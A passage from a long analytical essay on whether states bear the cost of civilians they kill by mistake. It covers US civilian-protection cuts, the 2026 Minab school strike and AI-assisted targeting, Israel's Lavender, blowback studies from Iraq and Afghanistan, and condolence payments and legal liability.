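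The argument about hesitation is weaker against this programme than against strict rules for opening fire. Wes Bryant, who worked at the centre, said in the Daily Herald that the civilian-protection staff did not make decisions about strikes and had no power of legal review. They could only advise, and a commander who thought their advice was too cautious could ignore it. The programme's slow start was a good reason to reform it, but it does not explain why the Pentagon kept so few of the specialists it had finally hired.

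Saving money was probably not the main motive, because $80 million is tiny by Pentagon standards. The cuts could reflect a low regard for foreign lives or a sincere belief that caution gets Americans killed. The commanders' answers suggest that caution had fewer drawbacks than Hegseth thought, at least in this programme.

An explanation based on a change of government also fits the hypothesis poorly. The United States bore about the same share of the harm in 2024 as in 2025, but the amount of harm its leaders chose to count changed. If a state protects foreigners mainly because its leaders decide to, that protection can end when the leaders change.

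### Was the programme restored?

In April 2026, about six weeks after the Minab strike, Colby proposed to Hegseth that the Pentagon restart the programme with 70 full-time staff, 35% of the original programme. He wrote that this would be enough to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. Every regional command would get a team again, and the centre would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders supported the plan. It would have left the programme at about the size offered by the mildest option in Hegseth's poll more than a year earlier.

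On 31 August, the Pentagon was still exploring the restoration, according to NPR's report *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (WNMU-FM, 2026). In September, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the group that met (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a restoration by early December. Colby had told the Inspector General that a review of the underlying policy would finish by the end of the year.

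### How many civilians did the US military kill in 2025?

The Pentagon's annual report lists 153 civilians killed in 2025. ProPublica gives the same number, along with 243 wounded, for the air campaign in Yemen that spring, so the official total seems to include no civilian deaths from elsewhere, although American forces also carried out strikes in Somalia that year. CBS News noted that the total also excludes everyone killed in airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Those strikes killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. The administration says the dead were drug traffickers and treats them as combatants, a classification that many legal experts reject.

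The British monitoring group Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in the Yemen campaign alone, and the Pentagon acknowledged roughly two-thirds of that number. The gap was much wider in the war against Islamic State, when the American-led coalition acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths and Airwars counted more than 8,000. The cuts do not seem to have made the official count worse, at least for Yemen. But most of the acknowledged deaths in Yemen came from two strikes, which were probably easier to confirm than dozens of small ones.

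As with friendly fire in the Second World War, deaths that nobody counts can hardly affect how the army behaves.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and a pharmacy beside it. Airwars (2026) reported at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), lawmakers cited reports that at least 175 people were killed, including about 120 children. They wrote that, if the reports were true, no American military operation had killed so many civilians in one incident since 1991.

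The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. In an image from December 2025, dozens of people appeared to be playing in the courtyard, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT.

A preliminary American inquiry concluded in March that the United States was responsible. Central Command's officers had prepared the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times story reprinted as Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Later reporting by the Los Angeles Times, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, explained how the information had stayed wrong for so long:

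- An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database.
- Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its replacement is years behind schedule.
- An extra check called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, was optional. It is unclear whether anyone used it.

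The software used to prepare targets also displayed alerts that some of the intelligence needed rechecking, and three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Egypt Independent reported that two sources described a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. As on the Vincennes in 1988, part of the system had a correct warning that the people in charge did not act on.

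Maven's role is less clear. Earlier reports said that Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter asking about the Pentagon's prewar target lists, which included the school. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed human error. In September, a Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed outdated imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems in the war had largely worked as programmed.

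Most of these accounts are compatible. No public evidence shows that Maven misidentified an image of a school as a barracks. It more likely passed on a record that people had failed to update. Relying on the software could still have contributed, because it let the military process targets faster than the remaining staff could check them. The strike was a failure by the definition used here, since nobody has suggested that commanders meant to hit a school. Whether it was a failure of AI depends on whether one blames the tool or the decision to use it that fast with so few people checking.

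The Pentagon has published very little about the attack. By June it had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, but it had said that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, yet the military had released no findings more than 120 days later. None appear to have come out by early December, more than nine months after the strike. The findings on the American pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003 took even longer, so the delay alone does not show indifference to foreigners.

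### Would the programme have saved the school?

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that former officials think the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year. Minab is a plausible example. The programme called for mapping civilians before an attack, and anyone who had looked at the December image would probably have noticed the playground. A 16-person red team might also have objected to bypassing the alerts.

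The programme would have improved the odds of preventing the harm, but nobody can say by how much. The mistake in the database went uncorrected during the years when the programme was growing. The programme's staff could not have stopped a commander who was determined to hurry, and with more than 1,000 targets to check, they might have missed this one.

The case fits the hypothesis only partly. The two missiles cost the United States a few million dollars, while the families lost their children, so the harm was overwhelmingly externalized. However, bad target records also hurt the military that uses them, because a missile aimed at an abandoned barracks is wasted. The military had known about weaknesses in its databases for years, and in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. That long neglect looks more like the Navy's failure to fix its faulty identification equipment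 than like indifference to foreign civilians.

The decision to ignore the alerts is better evidence for the hypothesis, because it shifted risk to whoever was in the buildings. But commanders also had a strong reason to hurry, because a delay in a surprise attack could have let Iran's leaders and missile crews escape. The best test would be whether commanders also ignore warnings that American troops or hostages might be inside a target, but no public record allows that comparison.

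### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system gives a rare view of the error rates and civilian deaths that an army may decide to accept. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

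According to the officers, the army approved the system after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% were correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The 90% is an average, so someone who barely reached the cut-off score was probably less likely than that to be a militant. The officers said that lowering the cut-off produced more names, and that one officer typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man.

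The officers also described limits on how many bystanders a strike could kill. The limit for a low-ranking militant was 15 or 20 civilians in the early weeks, and the limit for a senior commander sometimes exceeded 100. The army accepted these deaths in advance, so they were not failures in the sense used here. The 10% error rate did measure failures, though the army had knowingly accepted those as well.

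The choice of bomb is the clearest sign of risk being shifted onto others. The officers said the army preferred unguided bombs for low-ranking targets because precision bombs were expensive and scarce. An unguided bomb can destroy a whole building, so Israel saved on munitions while the target's neighbours bore more of the risk. Scarcity is a better excuse than price, since Israel also had to prepare for a larger war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

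The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently verify each target, and that officers assess every strike individually and do not attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive. It denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

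The dispute is partly about words, since software that ranks people by cross-referencing intelligence could fit both descriptions, but the two sides also disagree about how much human checking took place. Abraham's sources were anonymous, but a New York Times investigation in December 2024 separately found that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The reported limits on civilian casualties are therefore better supported than the 90% accuracy figure. The Israeli military has published no alternative to that figure.

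## Does civilian harm come back to the state that causes it?

A serious objection to calling civilian deaths an externalized cost is that they can also harm the state that causes them. Relatives of the dead may join the enemy, neighbours may stop passing on information, allies may withdraw access to bases, and voters at home may turn against the war. These costs would come on top of the wasted strikes that Central Command warned about. If they are large, the state bears a much larger share of the total cost than the death toll suggests, and self-interest alone might make it careful.

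The best evidence comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, where researchers could compare records of civilian deaths with the military's own logs of attacks.

### Attacks and tips in Iraq

Places with heavy fighting have both more civilian deaths and more attacks, so a simple comparison cannot show that one causes the other. In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Condra and Shapiro addressed this by arguing that, after accounting for how violent a district has been, whether a stray round hits a civilian is largely luck. The data fit this reasonably well. The number of attacks in a district in one week strongly predicted the number in the next (a correlation of 0.95), but the number of civilians killed by the American-led Coalition in one week barely predicted the number killed in the next (0.04).

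One study used weekly data from all 104 Iraqi districts between 2004 and early 2009, covering about 169,000 insurgent attacks. It grouped district-weeks with similar recent histories of violence and looked at what happened after the Coalition killed civilians. Each civilian death predicted 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. The median incident killed two people, so in an average district it led to about 0.9 extra attacks. The effect faded within two to five weeks.

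The direction of this effect is better established than its size. Condra and Shapiro also ran an ordinary regression on week-to-week changes, which gave an effect of 0.0027 attacks per death, about one-sixtieth of their other estimate. They acknowledge that the two methods use different samples and do not match exactly. The paper's abstract also reports no reaction against the Coalition in areas of mixed religion and ethnicity, but its tables show one there.

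Roadside bombs and direct gunfire became more common after Coalition killings, while rocket and mortar attacks did not. This suggests that attacks increased because residents shared less information with Coalition forces. A resident who sees someone burying a bomb can warn a patrol, but can do much less about a rocket fired from several kilometres away.

Shaver and Shapiro (2016) tested this more directly in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, using declassified records of tips to Coalition forces. Tips fell after those forces accidentally killed civilians. The data cover only 60 weeks in 2007 and 2008, but the 13 provinces studied include most of the violent parts of the country.

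Losing informants also affects software that ranks targets, because that software depends partly on what local people report. A resident who has stopped talking to the army will not tell it that a barracks has become a school.

Harming civilians does not always backfire. Condra and Shapiro cite a study of Chechnya by the political scientist Jason Lyall, who found that random Russian artillery fire on villages reduced later insurgent attacks from them. A state that cared only about its own losses could see this as a reason to harm civilians.

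### How much of the harm returned in Afghanistan?

A 2010 paper by Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Shapiro, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan*, found a longer-lasting reaction in Afghanistan. At a talk in Washington reported by RFE/RL, Shapiro said that avoiding two incidents that harmed civilians meant one fewer attack in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. In Helmand, the most violent province, he said, avoiding ten meant six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty.

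By these figures, if incidents in Helmand killed two civilians each, like the median one in Iraq, retaliation killed or wounded roughly one American for every 20 Afghan civilians killed. Even if a wound counts as much as a death, Americans suffered only about 5% of the total harm. A commander who cared only about American casualties should therefore adopt a rule that prevents ten such incidents only if the rule itself causes less than one American casualty.

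This estimate leaves out slower effects, such as Afghans deciding over several years to support the Taliban. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, measured this support in 204 villages in five provinces dominated by Pashtuns, the ethnic group from which the Taliban mainly drew its members. Asking villagers directly whether they supported the Taliban would have been dangerous and unreliable, so the interviewers asked about four reforms, such as building new prisons. They told some men that the Taliban had proposed the reform, told others that foreign forces had, and named no sponsor to a third group. If men liked the same reform better when told the Taliban had proposed it, that indicated support for the Taliban.

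*Support for Combattants*, the 2011 working paper on the same survey, reports that 37% of the 2,754 men interviewed said foreign forces had harmed them or their families in the past year, and 33% said the same of the Taliban. Men harmed by foreign forces were more favourable to the Taliban and less favourable to the foreign forces. Men harmed by the Taliban were only slightly less favourable to it, and no more favourable to the foreign forces. Foreign forces later approached 16% of the men they had harmed, usually with money, and the reaction was weaker among these men.

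The survey relies on what people said had happened to them, and a man who already supported the Taliban may have been quicker to blame foreigners. Military records of violence near each village showed no consistent link with attitudes.

Blame also did not match conduct. The working paper estimates that the Taliban killed 2,080 civilians in 2010 and foreign forces killed 440, yet the men interviewed thought the Taliban took far more care to avoid hurting innocent people. This weakens an army's incentive to be careful, because if villagers blame it for harm it did not cause, it will face some of the backlash however well it behaves.

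### The 2009 tactical directive

General Stanley McChrystal took command of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan in June 2009. On 2 July he issued a directive that limited air strikes on homes and set rules for searching them (Garamone, 2009, *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*). The text appears in a case study by Yosef, *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*. McChrystal accepted that restraint would expose troops to some risk, but he argued that alienating the population would expose them to far more.

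Western forces killed fewer civilians at first. By their own count, they killed 19 from the beginning of July to late August, compared with 151 in roughly the same period of 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). But eight weeks is a short time, and a week after that report, an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz killed dozens of civilians.

Kolenda (2016), in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, reports that ISAF caused 828 civilian deaths in 2008 and that the annual number had fallen 69% by 2012. He advised McChrystal and helped to shape the reforms, so he is not a neutral judge, but the fall is too large to be explained by how he presents the figures. He credits training, commanders' attention and a system for collecting and analysing data on each incident.

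The Washington Times (2013) argued that the directive led to more American soldiers' deaths. In 2010, 499 Americans died in Afghanistan, about three times as many as in 2008, while the number of troops roughly doubled, from 40,000 to 85,000. The death rate therefore rose from roughly 4 per 1,000 troops to 6. But in 2011, with the restrictions still in force, 419 of 100,000 troops died, which brought the rate back to about 4. Kolenda attributes the 2010 rise to newly arrived units fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. He found that the death rate in ground fighting was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first such directive.

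Critics also point to the battle of Ganjgal in September 2009, when American and Afghan troops were ambushed and could not get the artillery and air support they asked for. Several died. An official investigation blamed poor leadership at battalion headquarters. Some commanders had added their own restrictions to McChrystal's. In 2010 his successor, General David Petraeus, removed those additions and tightened the requirement to check for civilians before a strike.

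Neither side can prove its case from total deaths. If ISAF was killing about 570 fewer civilians a year by 2012, that might mean 285 fewer incidents and, by Shapiro's Helmand figure, about 29 fewer American casualties a year. In 2012, 319 Americans were killed and many more were wounded. An effect of that size, in either direction, would be too small to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

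The directive shows that an army can respond to costs that return to it, but the response came nearly eight years into the war. *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid and colleagues, 2016), based on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts, concluded that civilian harm had contributed significantly to the Taliban's growth, especially in 2002–04 and 2006–08, and that the reforms came too late to undo the damage. The interviews cannot show how large the Taliban would have been without that harm, which included house searches and detentions as well as deaths.

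One of Kolenda's own cases makes the mechanism plausible. A respected elder had supported the American presence until a rival gave US forces false information about him. US forces hunted him, and he began an insurrection that Kolenda's soldiers had to fight in 2007. He stopped about six months later, after American officers had spent time talking with local elders.

Kolenda also wrote that nobody had ever calculated the cost of such consequences in American casualties.

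### Allies and voters

Governments can punish a state more effectively than villagers can. Petraeus thought civilian deaths were threatening the coalition's relationship with Hamid Karzai, Afghanistan's president. In 2013, after an ISAF air strike killed ten civilians, Karzai banned such strikes in residential areas.

The clearest case of an ally withholding access followed the deaths of soldiers, not civilians. In November 2011, American aircraft mistakenly killed 24 Pakistani troops near the Afghan border. Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes into Afghanistan for seven months and made the United States leave an air base it had used for drones. Leon Panetta, the US defense secretary, estimated that rerouting supplies cost about $100 million a month. That was a lot for one mistake, but Pakistan controlled roads that NATO needed, and the dead were its own soldiers. Pakistan's government had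 tolerated many drone strikes that killed Pakistani villagers.

Voters seem to be a weaker source of pressure. In *Losing on the Home Front*, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues used surveys from eight NATO countries with troops in Afghanistan and found that battlefield deaths increased public demand for withdrawal. When a death coincided with a major sporting match, it got less press coverage and had much less effect on opinion. The study looked at deaths of a country's own soldiers. Foreign civilian deaths usually get less coverage than these, so they probably move voters less.

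### Drone strikes in Pakistan

American drones carried out more than 400 strikes in Pakistan, mostly in areas where the United States had no troops who could be attacked. Findings on the strikes' effects conflict, partly because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Period or method | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi, *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* | 2007–2011, records of strikes and attacks | Fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks |
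| Shah (2018) | Interviews and surveys | Little or no effect on militant recruitment |
| Mahmood and Jetter (2023), *Gone with the wind* | 2006–2016, daily wind conditions | Up to 19% of all terrorist attacks, with more than 3,000 deaths |

Mahmood and Jetter used wind because it makes drones harder to fly and has nothing to do with the militants' plans. If attacks rise after calm days with more strikes, the strikes are the likely cause. Simpler comparisons are less reliable because the CIA may strike more often when militants are already becoming more or less active. *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"* (Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues, 2023) reproduced all of the original results. Mahmood and Jetter's estimate therefore deserves more weight than the association that Johnston and Sarbahi found, but it covers strikes in general and cannot isolate the effect of civilian deaths.

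Shah's finding is compatible with retaliation, because militants who are already armed can retaliate without recruiting anybody. In Lawfare, Shah attributed recruitment to causes such as political grievances, state repression, Pakistan's sponsorship of militants and coercion by armed groups.

The 3,000 victims of the retaliation were killed in Pakistan. The United States faced protests and hostile opinion, but Pakistanis suffered the strikes and most of the additional violence. Blowback can therefore increase the externalized cost of an attack instead of returning it to the attacker.

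### Where little comes back

The reaction in Iraq and Afghanistan depended on conditions that many wars lack. Troops lived and patrolled near the people they harmed, and the 2010 study found that civilian casualties in one district had no effect on violence in neighbouring ones. The United States had no troops patrolling Minab when the missiles hit the school. Iran could retaliate as a state, but the two countries were already at war, so it is hard to tell how much additional military harm the mistake caused the United States.

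A government that expects a war to last a month also has little reason to worry about recruits who will take up arms in two years, and it may be out of office by then.

In a war between regular armies, the enemy does not depend on villagers' goodwill in the same way, because it conscripts its soldiers and finds many targets with its own drones and satellites. Angry civilians can still pass it information, particularly under occupation, but few are left to do so on a front line that most residents have fled.

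Victims must also know whom to blame. Only one side in Afghanistan had aircraft, so a villager whose house was bombed from the air knew who had done it. Where both armies fly cheap drones, often built from the same commercial parts, a family may never find out which one killed their son. Each army then bears only part of the resentment its mistakes create.

### Shaw's argument about shifting risk

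The British sociologist Martin Shaw argued in *The New Western Way of War* (2005) that Western armies deliberately move the danger of war from their soldiers to foreign civilians. In his account, governments concluded after Vietnam that the deaths of their own troops could lose them public support. They came to rely on air power and local allies, and they accepted repeated small massacres as accidents. This way of fighting makes a certain number of accidents predictable, even though no single one is intended.

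NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo is the usual example. NATO lost nobody in combat during the 78 days of bombing, while Human Rights Watch estimated that NATO attacks killed about 500 civilians. For much of the campaign, NATO aircraft flew high enough to avoid most air defences, which also made targets harder to identify.

Fetzer and colleagues' findings support Shaw's account of the politics, since voters did react to soldiers' deaths. Shaw's account also explains why an army might act this way even if it knows that civilian deaths can provoke retaliation. Soldiers' deaths are reported the next day, but an attack that a grieving family joins a year later will not be recognizable as retaliation.

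But fighting from the air does not always shift risk onto civilians, because a guided missile can be safer for them than an infantry battle in their street. After Afghan forces took over the ground war in 2013, they killed more and more civilians with artillery and mortars in populated areas, and Kolenda thought the loss of ISAF's more precise weapons was partly responsible.

The 2009 directive is the strongest counterexample to Shaw, because McChrystal knowingly moved some risk back to his own soldiers. He did so because they were fighting among the people whose support he needed. Shaw saw the occupation of Iraq as a crisis for the Western method, since it put troops within reach of those who resented them. Armed drones take troops back out of reach, so a commander whose operators sit in another country loses fewer people to revenge attacks and has less reason to issue a directive like McChrystal's,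 unless allies, courts or voters give the commander another reason.

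## Do payments and legal responsibility make states bear the cost?

Payments and legal responsibility might make a state bear the cost of the harm it causes even when revenge attacks cannot reach it. A state that paid the full value of every life it took by mistake would have a cost share close to 1 even if nobody retaliated. The United States, whose payments are the best documented, has paid between nothing and a few hundred thousand dollars per death for foreign victims. The amount seems to have depended more on the victims' government than on how careless the mistake was.

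### What Iraqi and Afghan families received

A *condolence payment* is money that an army gives to victims or their families without admitting legal liability. GAO's *Military Operations* (2007) described how the system worked in Iraq and Afghanistan. Families usually brought claims to the military, and an Army lawyer or a purchasing officer compared each claim with the unit's incident reports. They first considered the Foreign Claims Act, under which the US military compensates foreigners for harm outside combat, such as road accidents. Awards under the act could reach $100,000, or more with the approval of the Army's general counsel. Because the act excludes combat, the family of somebody killed by a stray shell could receive at most a condolence payment. A commander decided whether to pay and how much, and no rule required payment.

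Payments for a death were generally capped at $2,500. In Iraq, the same cap applied to injuries and damaged property from November 2004, so a family that lost two people and a car could receive at most $7,500, including $2,500 for the car. From April 2006, a general could approve up to $10,000 per death in extraordinary circumstances.

From fiscal year 2003 to 2006, the military reported more than $29 million in condolence payments, almost all of it in Iraq. It also reported about $1.9 million in *solatia*, similar payments that follow local custom. The total would cover about 12,400 deaths at $2,500 each, but the money also compensated people for injuries and for damage to houses and cars.

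The payments were small compared with the cost of weapons. A kit that turned an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one cost roughly $20,000 in those years, as much as the condolence payments for eight deaths at $2,500 each. A Tomahawk cruise missile now costs about $2 million, as much as the payments for 800 deaths at the old rate. If an army counted only the condolence payment as the cost of killing a bystander, it would refuse to spend $3,000 more on a munition that was certain to spare one.

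Most of the money came from the Commander's Emergency Response Program, a fund that Congress provided for local projects such as wells and schools. A condolence payment therefore mainly competed with other aid to Iraqis rather than with spending on missiles. Solatia came out of a unit's operating budget. Officials in Afghanistan told GAO that commanders preferred solatia because it left the emergency fund for other aid, so the choice of budget influenced their behaviour.

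The Pentagon learned little from the payments. It did not record how many requests it refused, and it never analysed why total payments in Iraq fell from $21.5 million in 2005 to $7.3 million in 2006. Commanders said they relied on reports of combat incidents when changing how they operated.

Payments can even reduce the harm that comes back to the army, as the Afghan survey by Lyall, Blair and Imai suggested. If a few thousand dollars prevents an attack that would have killed a soldier, the army gains more than it spent, while the victim's family still bears nearly all of the loss.

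### The fund the Pentagon hardly used

Defense One (2020) reported that the Pentagon made 611 payments worth about $1.64 million in 2019, all but six of them in Afghanistan. More than 200 went to people hurt while helping American forces, or to their survivors, rather than to victims of American mistakes.

Congress then created a separate authority for such payments in Section 1213 of the defence act for 2020. It allowed up to $3 million a year from 2020 to the end of 2022, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2023). Congress later extended it, but the payments almost stopped. Just Security's *For Another Year, DoD Fails to Make Condolence Payments*, written by two groups that help victims apply, counted none for 2020, one for 2021 and none for 2022. By 2024, Congress had authorized $15 million in total.

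The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 explains some of the fall in payments, but many older cases remained unpaid. In 2022, eight families from Mosul applied for payment over two air strikes in 2016. The Pentagon had confirmed civilian harm from both strikes within months, yet the families were still waiting in April 2024. The Pentagon had publicly promised payments to relatives of the ten civilians it killed by mistake in Kabul in 2021.

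A payment may be missing for reasons other than a state's refusal to pay. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) describes a strike in Iraq in December 2023 that killed two men and injured a third. An aid group tried to help the military offer payments, but the families wanted no further contact.

In 2025, three American strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) records a decision that payment would not be appropriate for any of the strikes, but gives no reason. The Houthis controlled the area, so delivering money safely would have been difficult. Cost was not the obstacle, because even $10,000 per death would have used only about half of one year's fund.

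More than nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, no public record shows a payment to the families. In September, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame. The July letter published by Senator Schiff's office contained requests for the investigation, a public version of it, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing, but not for compensation.

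American law may also prevent payments. Section 1213 lets commanders pay only people they judge friendly to the United States, a condition reflected in the title of the Department of Defense's *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians*. To pay Iranians whose children an American missile had killed during a war with Iran, a commander would have to judge them friendly.

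Iran has demanded reparations, as News Central TV's *Iran Demands Reparations Over Minab School Attack* reported in July. On 30 November, *'They never came home'* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reported the families' first civil court hearing in Tehran. An Iranian judge can order the United States to pay but has no practical way to collect.

### When a mistake breaks the law

The UN's International Law Commission completed its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts regularly apply them. Under the articles, a state must make reparation if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must restore what it can, pay for the damage it cannot undo, and acknowledge the wrong where neither is enough.

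Attributing wartime conduct to a state is rarely difficult, because a state is legally responsible for everything its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. This remains true when a weapon picks its own targets, since those forces deployed it. Responsibility is less clear for contractors who run targeting software, but a state is also responsible for people who act on its instructions.

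Deciding whether the state breached the law is the harder part. Suppose an officer has good intelligence that a building is a barracks, does everything feasible to verify it, as the law of war requires, and expects no civilian harm. The officer orders a strike, but the building is a clinic and 60 patients die. Most governments would say that an honest and reasonable mistake like this breaks no law, so the state owes nothing. Some scholars argue that a state breaches the ban on attacking civilians whenever its forces aim at something that is in fact civilian. On their view, the state would have to pay even though nobody had committed a crime.

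The majority view works like the negligence rule in Shavell's model, so a careful army pays nothing for its remaining mistakes.

AI makes it harder to say what counts as reasonable. If Israel's Lavender targeting system was about 90% accurate, as officers who described it said, the army knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong, but not which one. The law judges each attack separately and sets no numerical threshold for certainty. A 10% chance of error might be acceptable for one target, but across 37,000 names it makes thousands of errors almost certain. Strikes based on such a list could therefore kill many wrongly identified people without any single strike being clearly unlawful.

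Software also splits knowledge across an organisation. Before the Minab strike, an analyst had recorded changes at the school site, but the record never reached the official target database. The people who plan and approve an attack have the duty to verify its targets, and they could argue that they did not know about the changes. Reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence would make this a weak defence.

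The law requires only feasible precautions, so better software could expand the precautions armies must take. Comparing every target with a public map used to take many hours of staff time, but a program can do it almost instantly. An army that has such a program and doesn't use it would struggle to argue that its mistake was reasonable.

A state's liability depends as much on the evidence as on the law. In 2022, a district court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing an Afghan compound in 2007, largely because the state could not adequately show why its forces had considered the compound a military target. A state whose army keeps no log of what its software recommended could face the same problem if victims can bring a case.

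States usually have to bring international claims on their citizens' behalf, and few such cases end in payment. In 2022 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its conduct during a war two decades earlier. The award included $225 million for harm to people. The court thought Uganda owed reparation for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths, so even if all of that $225 million had been for deaths, it would have come to at most $22,500 per death. Uganda agreed to pay in instalments.

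### The claims over Iran Air 655

Iran took the United States to the ICJ in May 1989, ten months after the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data and shot down the airliner. Iran argued that the attack violated two aviation treaties and a 1955 friendship treaty between the two countries. The United States replied that the court had no jurisdiction. It had already offered the families money without accepting legal liability, and it maintained that the captain had acted in self-defence.

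The court never decided either question because the two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the shootdown. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the families of 248 Iranian victims. The rest settled unrelated claims, mainly about banks. Families received $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The United States expressed deep regret but did not admit liability.

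This was about 100 times the usual condolence payment in Iraq a decade later. The table compares several payments with $3 million, the value the US Department of Transportation placed in the mid-2000s on preventing one death. The percentages are not adjusted for inflation, so they are rough.

| Victims | Payment per death | Share of $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Yemeni civilians, 2025 | Nothing | 0% |
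| Iraqi civilians, mid-2000s, usual payment | $2,500 | 0.08% |
| Iraqi civilians, 2006, highest payment | $10,000 | 0.3% |
| Congolese civilians, paid by Uganda | At most $22,500 | Under 1% |
| Iranians on Iran Air 655 | About $249,000 | 8% |
| American sailors on the Stark, paid by Iraq | About $739,000 | 25% |

The last row comes from the mistaken Iraqi attack on the USS Stark. Iraq agreed in 1989 to pay $27.3 million for the 37 deaths. The United States had helped Iraq during its war with Iran, which ended in 1988, and Iraq still had good reason to stay on good terms with it.

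China also had influence. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps and picked the wrong building, a mistake much like the one in Minab. The United States paid $4.5 million to the families and the injured, plus $28 million for the building. The payments were nominally voluntary, but the bombing had badly damaged relations with a nuclear power.

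In the earlier example of a $10 billion failure, a state that bears less than 5% of the cost spends nothing on safety, and condolence payments alone would leave its share far below that. A state that bears 8% would spend about $25 million, when $150 million would be best for everyone. Even 8% is higher than usual, because Iran Air 655 was a famous case and the families of most civilians killed by mistake get nothing. The settlement also probably had little effect on the Navy, since the US Treasury normally pays such settlements from a general fund, and it would not have changed the captain's own budget.

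Iran itself later faced a similar claim. In January 2020, its air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran blamed a crew that had failed to realign its radar after moving. It offered $150,000 per victim, the lower of the two rates it had accepted in 1996. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the ICJ in 2023. Many of the dead were Iranian, so Iran bore much of the loss, but the crew had still not been careful enough.

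### Suing in American courts

Relatives of some of the people on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and several companies that had helped build Aegis, and lost. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court found that the government had kept its immunity from lawsuits over combat "during time of war". Neither the US nor Iran had declared war, but the court thought the fighting in the Gulf qualified. It added that the result would be the same whether the ship had hit its intended target or another one.

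One purpose of liability is to make people more careful. The court concluded that Congress had not wanted American forces to be more careful in battle, when boldness might be necessary, so it deliberately rejected the incentive that Shavell's model relies on. The judges also thought it would be odd to compensate the few victims of negligence when war creates so many innocent victims on all sides.

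The claims against the companies failed for a related reason. If the makers of Aegis had owed a duty of care to the people its missiles hit, lawsuits would have brought back the caution that the immunity was meant to remove. A contractor that makes a confusing display therefore had little to fear from lawsuits by the passengers' families, though it still had to satisfy the Navy.

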